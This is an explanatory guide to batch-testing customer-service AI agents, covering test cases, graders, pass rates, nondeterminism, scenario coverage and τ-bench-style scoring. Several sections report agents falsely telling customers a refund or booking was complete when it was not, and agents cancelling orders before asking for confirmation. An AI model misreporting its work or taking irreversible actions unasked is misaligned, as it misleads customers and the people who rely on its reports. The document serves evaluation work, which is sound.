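# Testing conversational AI agents at scale: test cases, batch runs, pass rates and instruction adherence

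## What a batch test of a conversational agent consists of

A conversational AI agent is a program that talks with a person and can act on that person's behalf, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Companies that deploy these agents and researchers who study them test them in batches. They prepare a few hundred conversations, run the agent through them without real customers, and use software to score the results. The method borrows from ordinary software testing, but much of the difficulty comes from the fact that an agent may behave differently each time it runs.

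An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names two other components, instructions and tools. The instructions are the company's rules, written in ordinary language, which the model receives along with the conversation. The tools are functions in other software that the model can call. Some only fetch data, like an order lookup, while others change a record or send an email. The agent runs in a loop. The model produces either a message for the customer or a request to run a tool. When it requests a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Besides giving a customer wrong information, as a chatbot without tools can, an agent can send money to the wrong person.

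Batch testing of these agents is recent. On 20 November 2024, the business software company Salesforce (2024) announced its Agentforce Testing Center, which generates hundreds of synthetic customer requests and runs them in parallel to measure how often the agent reaches the right outcome. The product was in a closed pilot at the time, and general release was planned for early December. Research benchmarks with simulated customers, such as τ-bench, date from the same year.

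### One refund request, from test case to report

A test case is one scenario with defined inputs, a starting state and criteria for success. A hypothetical online shop has written 200 of them for a support agent that handles refunds, order changes and complaints. In case 17, a customer called Mara wants her money back for a €38 kettle that arrived cracked nine days ago. The starting state is a test copy of the shop's database containing her account, the order and a 30-day refund policy. To succeed, the agent must verify Mara's identity before issuing the refund, as its instructions require, and tell her the amount. The order must also have exactly one refund of €38 at the end.

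Researchers build similar tests. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), each simulated refund request includes a customer, an order worth between €24 and €480, a refund window of 14, 30 or 60 days, and a decoy customer whom the agent might confuse with the real one. In four of the six scenarios, the agent should refuse the refund and escalate, for instance because the window has closed or the order belongs to somebody else. The agent must check eligibility itself, because the refund tool issues a refund whenever the order exists, it hasn't already been refunded, and the amount is positive and no larger than the order total.

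A trial is one attempt by the agent at one test case. The harness, the software that runs the tests, loads Mara's starting state, gives the agent its instructions and tools, and delivers the first message. If the test has several turns, a second language model, the user simulator, plays Mara from a short brief. The shop's 200 cases form a suite, and it runs five trials of each case, for 1,000 trials in all. One submitted run of the suite against one version of the agent is a test job. Many papers write "task" for test case, and Salesforce's *Trust Your Agents*, a training page for its customers, uses "utterance" for the customer's input. The same page warns that test runs can modify real customer records, so the shop works on a copy of its database.

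Each trial produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, such as whether the database contains a refund. A grader then decides whether the trial meets a criterion. The grader can be code, a person, or a language model that reads the transcript, usually called an LLM judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, sketches a refund case that uses several graders. Code checks that the refund went through and that the agent called the identity-verification tool, a cap limits the conversation to ten turns, and an LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The identity check is an example of instruction adherence, which is how closely the agent's words and actions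 follow its instructions.

The shop counts a trial as passed only if every grader passes it. Case 17 takes up one line in the report, which lists version 42 of the agent, five trials and three passes. The headline figure above it is the pass rate, the share of trials that succeed, averaged over test cases. If the agent always succeeds in 100 of the shop's cases and half the time in the other 100, its average pass rate is 75%.

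### A refund in the transcript and none in the database

One of Mara's failed trials might end with the agent writing that her €38 refund is done while the refunds table is empty. This can happen because the model produces its messages and tool calls both as text, and nothing forces the two to agree. The agent may have looked up the order, read the policy and written the closing message without calling the refund tool, or it may have called the tool, got an error and written the message anyway. Only the tool call affects the database. In the *trajectory-judge* environment, the software ignores the text of the agent's reply.

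In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded trials from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases, with models from eight families. Of these trials, 1,730 failed because the final state did not match the expected one, and in 616 of those failures the agent's last message claimed success. In the airline and retail cases, such claims appeared in 45–48% of failures, or about one conversation in ten. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, it was 3%. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 such trials.

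The label covers slightly more than cases where no refund was recorded. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", so an agent that refunded the wrong amount and reported success would probably count too. The difference matters little to the shop, because the customer thinks the matter is closed either way.

An agent's false claim can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that skipped the requested snapshot of the web page. It entered two flights in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and falsely told the user that the booking was complete. A grader who checked only the conversation or the calendar would have passed the run.

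The shop's first grader reads only the refunds table. The shop still needs the transcript for the other two criteria, because an agent that pays Mara without verifying her identity leaves the same refund in the table as one that checked.

### Why the same test can end differently

Mara's case may pass if it is run again without changing the agent. The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens.

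*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy support agent that has just read a refund request and has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates to a human 20%, asks a clarifying question 14% and denies the request 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of lookups to 87%. Here a different token means a different tool call, rather than only different phrasing, as is often the case in a plain chatbot. The call returns a different result, which stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation.

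Setting the temperature to zero should in principle make the output the same every time. Division by zero is undefined, so software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

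A model can respond differently to the same request because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up its sums. A busy server and a quiet one therefore compute slightly different scores for the same request. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that ordinary text generation varies because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result each time.

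When the researchers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang serving software, reports a slowdown of about 34% for the same kind of fix. Teams that run their own model can accept slower runs in exchange for repeatable answers, but teams that use a model through a commercial service usually don't have that option. The provider may also change the underlying system without notice, a problem that *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) raises for researchers.

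An agent's score can change when the same test is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, in 12 configurations, half of them at temperature zero. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores at temperature zero varied no less than the rest. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's output matched for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and produced a broken patch, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

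A temperature of zero can also make the agent worse. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If a team tests at zero but deploys at another temperature, its results may not reflect how the agent performs for customers.

Results for customer service agents look similar to those for coding agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each case, including a set of τ-bench's airline cases, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. The models still often solved a case on one attempt and failed it on another. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can't be run at temperature zero because their providers offer no temperature setting.

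Even if the agent were perfectly repeatable, the conversation would vary between trials, because the user simulator is also a language model that samples its words. In one trial Mara gives her order number at once, and in the next she spends two turns complaining about the kettle. The agent is then responding to different text, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remain sensitive to rewording that preserves the meaning.

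Tools and data can also vary between runs. A lookup can time out. If the test case gives the delivery date as 3 March instead of "nine days ago", it will start failing in April, when the 30-day window has closed and the agent correctly declines the refund. If the harness doesn't reset the database after Mara's first trial, the agent in the second trial finds an order that has already been refunded. Grading can vary too, because an LLM judge may give the same transcript a different verdict on a second reading.

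### One failed trial and one failed software test

Ordinary software tests have much less of this problem. A programmer testing a refund function gives it Mara's order and checks that it returns 38. If it returns 35, the function has a bug, and running the test again will give 35 again. Some tests are "flaky", meaning they fail at random, but programmers generally treat this as a defect to fix. The shop should keep ordinary tests for its refund tool, where one failure is usually conclusive.

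One failed trial proves that the agent can fail that case. For some failures, such as paying a stranger, the shop may not need to know more. But one trial gives little evidence of how often the failure happens or whether yesterday's change to the instructions caused it.

Suppose the shop ran each of its 200 cases once, then ran them all again without changing anything. Each of the 100 unsteady cases has an even chance of giving a different verdict the second time, so about 50 would flip, about 25 of them from pass to fail. An engineer used to software tests would look for a bug behind the 25 new failures, but they would be due to chance. The total would stay near 150 passes out of 200 both times, so it would not show that a quarter of the individual verdicts had changed. This is why each case is run five times, and why measures such as pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a case succeed,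 are used alongside the average.

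## Choosing which scenarios to cover

Five trials of Mara's refund show how reliably the agent handles one cracked kettle, but not how it handles a customer who wants a refund for somebody else's kettle or who changes her mind halfway through. An agent can pass every case in a suite and still fail in a situation nobody thought to include, so the shop has to decide what its 200 cases should cover before anyone writes them.

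### Requests, rules, conditions and behaviour

The shop starts by listing what customers ask for. It uses refunds, order changes and complaints as broad headings, then looks through old support tickets for narrower requests, such as a partial refund or a new delivery address.

Then it lists every rule the agent must follow. Somebody has to read the agent's instructions, the help articles it searches and the code of its tools, because any of them may contain rules. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats each condition in a policy as a boundary between requests that the agent must handle differently. The 30-day rule puts Mara's nine-day-old order on one side and a six-week-old order on the other. Each rule needs at least one case on each side, because an agent that refunded every order would pass Mara's case without applying the rule.

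The next scenarios to cover are those where something complicates the request: the customer leaves out information, the order isn't eligible, or a tool returns an error. Developers often neglect to test error handling. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well existing tests exercise the code around an agent's model where that code branches on the model's output. The tests fully covered 15 of 30 branches that enforce a policy, but only 9 of 51 that handle error recovery. These figures count branches in code rather than scenarios in a suite, but they are a good reason to include tool errors.

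The last list is of customer behaviour. Customers argue, give the wrong details and change their minds. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changes of mind exposed some of the most expensive mistakes found with the paper's testing tool, AgentEval. In one test, the simulated customer asked an airline agent to cancel an $8,872 booking, then withdrew the request in the next message. The agent had already cancelled the booking without asking for confirmation. In another test, a retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm, then said it couldn't undo the cancellation.

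Combining the lists produces far too many scenarios to run them all. In one AdaT² experiment, 126 statements about an agent's rules and 91 ways of altering a test made 11,466 pairs, but a single run could cover only 400.

### Covering every pair

A coverage table is one way to choose scenarios. Suppose the shop picks five features of a conversation. Three have three possible values each (the request, the state of the order and the customer's behaviour), and two have two (whether the customer gives the order number and whether the tools work). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The nine cases below, invented for this example, together include every possible pair of values from two different features at least once.

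| Case | Request | Order | Customer | Order number | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | Eligible | Cooperates | Given | All work |
| 2 | Refund | Too late | Wants to skip the identity check | Given | One times out |
| 3 | Refund | Someone else's | Changes their mind | Forgotten | All work |
| 4 | Order change | Eligible | Wants to skip the identity check | Forgotten | All work |
| 5 | Order change | Too late | Changes their mind | Given | All work |
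| 6 | Order change | Someone else's | Cooperates | Forgotten | One times out |
| 7 | Complaint | Eligible | Changes their mind | Given | One times out |
| 8 | Complaint | Too late | Cooperates | Forgotten | All work |
| 9 | Complaint | Someone else's | Wants to skip the identity check | Given | All work |

"Too late" means that the refund window has closed, the parcel has already left, or the deadline for complaints has passed. A customer who has forgotten the order number can give an email address instead. Any two values from different columns appear together in at least one row. For example, case 6 combines somebody else's order with a time-out. The table needs all nine cases because the three requests and three order states make nine pairs, and each case can hold only one of them.

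This method saves more tests as the problem grows. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) use 10 tests to cover every pair of settings across 72 possible computer configurations. They also cover every combination of three settings among ten on-off options with 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for testing all the combinations. For n features with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t values grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding another feature therefore requires few extra tests, while moving from pairs to triples requires many more. For the shop, triples would take at least 27 cases.

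Pairwise selection relies on most failures needing only one or two values to trigger them. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of at most two accounted for 93%. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. This evidence comes from conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep-learning systems, describes the same idea as an assumption of the method. The assumption may hold less well for a language model, because its failures can depend on a customer's exact wording, and the table has no column for that.

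The shop's own table has a gap of this kind. None of the nine cases combines an eligible refund with a tool that times out, since that takes three particular values at once. In that situation, an agent might tell Mara that her money is on its way when the refund has failed. Case 2 doesn't fill the gap because its order is past the deadline, so a correct agent never calls the refund tool, and only the order lookup can time out. The shop should add the missing case by hand, along with any other combination where a mistake would be serious.

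### Where the cases come from

The table describes kinds of conversation. Somebody still has to supply the customers, orders and wording.

Production failures are the most convincing source of scenarios because each one has already happened to a customer. Anthropic advises teams with a live agent to turn the failures reported in their bug tracker and support queue into test cases, starting with those that affect users most. But customers report only some problems, mostly severe ones. If the agent gives a customer the wrong deadline and she believes it, she has no reason to complain. A new agent also has no production failures to collect.

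Support logs are better for learning how often each request comes up and how people phrase it. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation* recommends keeping awkward or inconsistent prompts as they are, since the aim is to mirror reality. It describes the ideal starting point as a year of production traffic with the exact inputs, labels and scoring logic, but says this almost never exists. Test sets that customers supply are more often skewed or incompletely labelled. If the shop's older logs record conversations with human staff, they also may not show how people would write to a bot.

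Experts can supply cases that are rare in the logs. A member of the refunds team, for example, will know about customers who return a gift and want the money on their own card. But experts are slow and expensive, and they tend to write cases they already worry about. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends mixing production data, answers written by domain experts and historical logs, and suggests using language models to help find more examples and edge cases.

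A language model can write a thousand test cases in an afternoon, but they are often generic and repetitive if it is simply asked for test queries. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, suggest first choosing the features, as in the shop's table, and writing 20 combinations by hand to understand the problem. A model then produces more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a customer's message. Separating the two steps reduces repetitive phrasing. If most combinations make sense, they recommend generating all of them and filtering out the impossible ones. If many don't, they suggest having the model propose combinations directly, which gives more realistic results but misses rare scenarios. They also note that synthetic data can't show how common a failure is in production.

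Models can generate tests for an agent without seeing its instructions. AgentEval holds 12 exploratory conversations with the agent, or 16 for a banking agent with more services, and writes tests from what it observes. On four simulated customer-service agents, its tests of ordinary workflows covered 72% to 95% of the documented behaviours. Generated tests need checking, however. AdaT² works similarly, and 12% to 26% of its tests, depending on the domain, were based on something false or unsupported, or didn't test a boundary. A language model made those judgements, and it agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60 tests.

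It makes sense for the shop to take the list of requests from the logs, the first test cases from real failures and the rare cases from experts, and to use a model to fill the gaps in the table.

### IntellAgent's policy graph

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) also uses software to choose the combinations. The open-source system takes an agent's policy and the structure of its database, and produces complete test cases, called events.

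A language model first splits the policy into flows, such as cancelling an order, and extracts the rules that apply to each. It rates the difficulty of every rule and scores pairs of rules from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to come up in the same conversation. The rules become the nodes of a graph, and each edge is labelled with the score for the two rules it connects.

To create an event, the program picks a starting rule and takes a random walk through the graph. At each step it moves to another rule, favouring edges with high scores, and it stops when the total difficulty of the rules it has collected reaches a target. Higher targets give longer walks and harder events.

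Suppose a walk through the shop's policy has a target total difficulty of 8 and starts at "refund within 30 days", which has a difficulty of 2 (all figures here are invented). Edges lead from this rule to "verify identity" with a score of 9, "refund to the original payment method" with 8, and "vouchers for late delivery" with 3. If the program chooses in proportion to the scores, it has an 8/20, or 40%, chance of picking the payment rule. Suppose it picks that rule, which also has a difficulty of 2, bringing the total to 4. The walk then moves to "only the buyer can receive the refund for a gift", which has a difficulty of 4, and stops because the total has reached 8.

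A language model turns the collected rules into a customer's story and a description of what the agent should do. In this example, Mara received the kettle as a gift and wants the refund on her own card, and the agent should explain that the money can only go back to the buyer. The system then fills in specific people and orders and creates matching records in the test database, so the agent finds a gift order when it looks.

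Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 events per domain. They found that models' scores on these events correlated with their scores on the manually written τ-bench, which supports using the events to compare models but doesn't establish that each event is sound.

The walk favours rules that commonly occur together, so it produces plausible conversations but may never reach an unusual pair, unlike the coverage table, which is built to include every pair. *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (2024) describes an earlier system that adjusts its random walks to reach more of the graph. Because a graph built from a company's procedures contains only well-behaved customers, the system also inserts off-topic or hostile customer messages at some points, for example with a probability of 20%.

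### Cases in which the agent should not act

If the shop's suite had equal numbers of eligible and ineligible refund cases, an agent that paid everyone who asked would score 50%, as would one that refused everyone, and only an agent that applied the rules could do better. If every case were eligible, the agent that always paid would get the right outcome every time, and so would the agent that always refused if every case were ineligible.

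A team that tests in only one direction may also push its agent in that direction, since every change that raises the score looks like an improvement. Anthropic faced this problem when testing web search in its Claude.ai chatbot. Checking only that the model searched when it should might have led to a model that searched for almost everything, so the team wrote cases in both directions. The model should search for the weather but answer from its own knowledge when a user asks who founded Apple. The team revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

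For the shop, the equivalent of an unnecessary search is an unauthorised refund, which is harder to undo. Cases that call for a refusal shouldn't displace the other cases, though, because a customer with a valid claim also loses money when the agent turns her away.

Automatically generated suites usually test only one side of a boundary. AdaT² covered 75 explicitly defined boundaries for its airline agent but tested both sides of only 13. For the telecom agent, it tested both sides of 7 out of 77, and AgentEval did so for 1 out of 64. In all four domains, each tool tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries it reached. When a rule contains a number, testers can easily cover both sides by copying the case and moving the number across the limit. For example, a refund requested on day 29 and an otherwise identical one on day 31 test whether the agent applies a 30-day window,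 and a difference between their results is easy to interpret.

### Measuring what a suite covers

Once a suite exists, its owners can check how much of the policy it tests. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study from IBM Research published in August 2026, propose two measures based on requests that break a rule. A language model reads the policy, which they have divided into N numbered items, together with a test case's description and starting data. It then lists the items that the customer's request violates. If V(t) is that list for test case t, and the suite B contains |B| cases, then

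violations per task = (1/|B|) × Σ |V(t)|, summed over all cases t in B

violation coverage = (number of policy items that at least K cases violate) / N

Koren and colleagues set K to 3. The first measure indicates how demanding the average case is, and the second how much of the policy the suite challenges. They count only violations because nearly every case touches most of the policy in some way, so counting relevant items would give almost any suite a high score. The drawback is that a suite made up entirely of forbidden requests could score very well, though they agree that a good suite also needs permitted requests.

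The shop's nine cases contain nine violations, or 1.0 per case. Three requests concern somebody else's order, three involve skipping the identity check, one breaks the refund deadline, one the change deadline and one the complaint deadline. If the policy has 20 rules (another invented figure), only two are violated in three cases, so the coverage is 10%. With K set to 1, it would be 25%. Even if the cases cover every pair in the table, they may not test rules that the table leaves out.

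Two further scores, each from 1 to 10, measure consistency. One rates how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request, and the other how well it complies with the policy.

To test the measures, Koren and colleagues used IntellAgent to generate five suites for an airline and five for a retailer, with 975 synthetic tasks in total. For each domain they used five language models of very different ability, from GPT-5.4 down to Llama-3.2-1B, assuming that stronger models write better cases. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2-Flash, then scored every suite, although the first two had also written some of the suites. In the airline domain, all four measures ranked the suites as expected with every judge. In retail, 92% of the comparisons on average matched the expected order.

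That result depends on the assumption about stronger models, so the researchers also corrupted the suites on purpose. The score for fit with the request fell steadily as they swapped the expected behaviour between 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the cases in each suite. The other three scores fell substantially when they judged airline cases against the retail policy and vice versa. These tests used only one judge, Gemini-2-Flash, and the corruption was crude. They show that the measures can detect a serious mismatch, but not that the measures would detect a refund window that is wrong by one day.

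For the comparison with human judgement, a single annotator, who was also one of the authors, rated only 50 tasks. Koren and colleagues compared these ratings with each judge's scores using Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the tasks in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, with the best agreement on the number of violations, at 0.55 to 0.67. That is good enough to flag suspicious cases for a reviewer, but too weak for deleting cases automatically.

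The researchers then scored the 50 airline cases of τ³-bench, a hand-written successor to τ-bench that corrects flaws in earlier versions. Two judges gave the cases 3.50 and 4.54 for fit with the request, and 5.28 and 3.80 for compliance with the policy. The suites from the weakest generators scored roughly the same. Koren and colleagues caution that the consistency scores don't prove the cases are poor. τ³-bench usually records only the final result, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, while the stronger synthetic suites spell out every step. The judges deduct points for missing steps even when the recorded result is correct.

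They also found that τ³-bench has a violation coverage of 0.31 to 0.46 and only 0.38 to 0.60 violations per task, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the strongest synthetic suites. They conclude that no task challenges a substantial share of the policy, but the figures don't quite establish this. A rule violated in only two cases still counts as uncovered when K is 3, and a suite of 50 cases has fewer chances to reach three than a suite of 100. For τ³-bench, the judge also lacked the starting data, so it could miss a violation that depends on a fact in the database, such as the date of a booking.

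Coverage matters for catching later mistakes. Lin and colleagues planted eight faults in an airline agent, each by rewriting one passage of its policy. AdaT²'s 300 tests detected all eight, while AgentEval's 90 detected five. AgentEval's suite had 0, 3 and 1 tests of the rules affected by the three faults it missed, compared with 7, 13 and 13 in AdaT²'s suite.

### Twenty cases or a hundred

Advice on how many cases to start with varies. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures a great start, and says teams often delay testing because they think they need hundreds. ServiceNow's *General guidelines for AI agent and agentic workflow evaluation* (2025), written for users of its business software, recommends preparing at least 100 scenarios before an automated evaluation.

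The two recommendations suit different stages. Early in development, a change to the instructions often has a large effect, and a few dozen cases are enough to notice it. If the agent fails 30 of 40 known problems on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, the shop doesn't need another 160 cases to know that Tuesday's version handles those problems better. ServiceNow's number applies once an agent has passed manual tests and the team wants to find gaps and judge whether it is ready for deployment. A set of 40 old failures is a poor basis for that decision because it leaves out problems that haven't come up yet.

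Neither number comes with a supporting calculation, and neither guarantees coverage. Testing both sides of every rule in a 20-rule policy can take up to 40 cases, or fewer if some cases test several rules at once. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by Husain and Shankar, recommends reviewing about 100 varied conversations to discover how an agent fails, with at least the first 30 reviewed without a model's suggestions. It adds that suites for repeated use often grow to 100 cases or more, and that their final size should depend on whether they cover every important workflow and known failure. Suite size also affects how precisely the pass rate can be measured, which is a separate statistical question.

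### Real traffic and hard cases

The mix of cases affects the pass rate as much as the agent does. The shop's 75% comes from an even split between cases the agent always passes and cases it passes half the time. If the cases it always passes made up 90% of the suite, the same agent would score 95%.

A suite that mirrors real traffic includes each kind of request about as often as customers make it. Its pass rate is therefore an estimate of how often the agent will succeed after release, provided the simulated conversations resemble real ones. But most of its cases will be routine. If one customer in 500 asks for a refund on somebody else's order, a representative sample of 200 conversations will probably contain no such request.

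A suite designed around hard cases includes that request on purpose, perhaps in ten versions. This makes it much better at finding failures, but its pass rate doesn't predict what customers will experience. *AI Evals* warns that a team passing all its tests is probably not challenging the agent enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That advice is reasonable for a hard suite, but in a suite that mirrors traffic, 70% would mean that the agent fails about three customers in ten.

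The shop needs both, and it can keep them in one collection if it labels each case with its source and kind of request. It should report the two pass rates separately, or reweight the cases to match real traffic when it wants a single forecast. Otherwise, adding 20 difficult refund cases would lower the overall pass rate, and a reader might think the agent had got worse.

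## Writing test cases with a defensible right answer

A test suite can cover every rule in the shop's policy and still mislead the shop if its cases contain mistakes. Engineers usually respond to a failed case by changing the agent, so a wrong expected answer may lead them to make a correct agent break the policy. Whoever writes a case therefore needs to be able to defend its expected answer to a colleague who disagrees.

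### Case 17 in full

Running Mara's case requires exact records for the harness and exact criteria for the graders. The complete version below is invented, like the rest of the shop.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting records | The test clock reads 12 March 2026. Mara's order 5517 contains one kettle at €38, which arrived on 3 March. Her order 5530 contains a toaster, also €38, which works. She paid for both by card. The refunds table is empty. |
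| Customer's goal | Mara wants her money back because the kettle arrived cracked. She doesn't want a replacement. She knows her order number, email address and postcode. The agent can't see this brief. |
| Required outcome | The refunds table contains exactly one row: order 5517, €38, to Mara's card. The agent has told her the amount. |
| Forbidden actions | Issuing a refund before the identity check succeeds. Changing order 5530 or any other customer's records. |
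| Permitted variation | The agent may find the order by number or by email address, reread the policy, or offer a replacement once. It may write "€38", "38 euros" or "€38.00". |
| Reference solution | Look up order 5517, verify Mara's identity with her postcode, refund €38 to her card, and tell her the amount. |

The fixed clock keeps the order inside the 30-day window whenever the test runs. The test case includes the toaster because an agent that refunds the wrong order also pays out €38, and a grader that checked only the amount would pass it. Forbidden actions need their own entry because some leave no trace in the final records. The permitted variation is the hardest part to write because the author has to imagine good behaviour that differs from their own.

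The agent must also be able to find out everything the graders will check. If a grader looks for the refund amount in a message, the shop's instructions must tell the agent to state it. Anthropic describes a coding task in which the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, even though the tests looked for the file in one particular place. In another set of tasks, the instructions asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

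A reference solution proves that a test case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer, but it has to stay out of the agent's prompt. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because its file of worked examples contained cases from the test set.

### A row in a spreadsheet

Salesforce's *Set Up Testing Criteria*, a lesson for users of its Testing Center, teaches a much simpler format. Each test is one row with four columns: the utterance, the expected subagent (the part of the agent that should handle the request), the expected actions and a description of the expected response. In the template's first example, the utterance is "Summarize account Acme" and the expected actions are IdentifyRecordByName and SummarizeRecord. Only the utterance and one other column are required.

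Mara's row might contain the message "My kettle arrived cracked, please refund order 5517", a refunds subagent, an identity check followed by a refund, and "confirms a refund of €38". But the row holds only one customer message, and a correct agent would reply by asking Mara to prove who she is, so the test would end before the refund. The shop could avoid this by supplying her details in advance as context variables, which the tool provides for values the agent needs as input, but the row would still test different things from the full case.

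| What the agent does | Four-column row | Full case |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the request to the wrong subagent | Detects it | Misses it if the outcome is right |
| Reports a refund without calling the refund tool | Detects it | Detects it |
| Calls the refund tool, gets an error and reports success | Misses it | Detects it |
| Refunds €83 but writes "€38" | Misses it | Detects it |
| Refunds the toaster but writes "kettle" | Misses it | Detects it |
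| Uses a different but valid lookup | May fail the agent wrongly | Accepts it |

The row misses the third, fourth and fifth because it lists actions by name only, and the reply sounds right in each case. Salesforce's *Add Custom Evaluation Criteria to a Test Case* explains how to close part of this gap by adding a check that compares a string or number with an action's input or output. Its example checks that the agent addressed a drafted email to "Jon". The shop could likewise check that the refund call contained order 5517 and the number 38. These checks cover only the tool's input and output, not the refunds table.

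The short format is still useful. Someone on the refunds team can write dozens of rows in an afternoon without knowing how the database works. There is also no final state to check when a question needs only one reply, such as how long a refund takes.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench, built by the company Sierra, uses something close to the full case. It has 50 airline cases and 115 retail cases. Each of the two domains has a database of customers and their bookings or orders, a set of tools that read or change those records, and a written policy. The agent receives the policy and the tools, but it can reach the database only through the tools. The user simulator works from a hidden instruction, so the agent has to discover what the customer wants by talking to them.

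Each case also comes with an annotated answer. This is a list of the tool calls that a correct agent would make, plus any information that the customer must hear. When the conversation ends, the harness loads a fresh copy of the database and carries out the annotated calls on it. It then compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. The database check, r_action, is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they differ. The output check, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information and 0 if anything is missing. The reward is their product:

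r = r_action × r_output

The agent therefore has to pass both checks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a retail case in which the customer returns five items from three orders and the agent's messages must contain the text "918.43", the total of the prices. An agent that processed all the returns correctly but added up the prices wrongly would score 1 × 0 = 0.

This scoring needs no LLM judge, so the same trial always gets the same reward. It is also strict, because an agent that completes four of the five returns gets no reward. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That is true, but a partly completed request is of little use to Mara. The shop can use pass or fail for its headline figure and record the separate checks for the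 engineers.

τ-bench's designers warn that a full reward doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. Like the shop's refunds table, the final database doesn't show whether the agent skipped a required step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. An agent that refuses everything also gets full marks in any case where it should refuse, unless the case requires particular output.

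### Final state or tool calls

Other benchmarks grade the steps an agent takes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) classifies three tool-use benchmarks, API-Bank, MCP-RADAR and FuncBenchGen, as grading the trace of the agent's actions, and τ-bench as grading the state.

The main reason to check the final state is that an agent can reach the correct result in many ways. Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. A test can instead list every acceptable sequence, but this soon becomes tedious. Cuadron and colleagues list five orders in which the agent may process the five returns above. A check on the final database accepts all of them, since returning the same items in a different order leaves the same records.

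A state check can also be too rigid. In one retail case, the customer could reasonably cancel an order because they had ordered by mistake or because they no longer needed it, but the annotated answer allowed only the second reason. The database stores the reason, so a valid cancellation could fail. In an airline case, the passenger could end up with no checked bags or with three free ones, but the original answer accepted only the first. Test writers can fix this by comparing only the fields that matter or by listing several acceptable final states.

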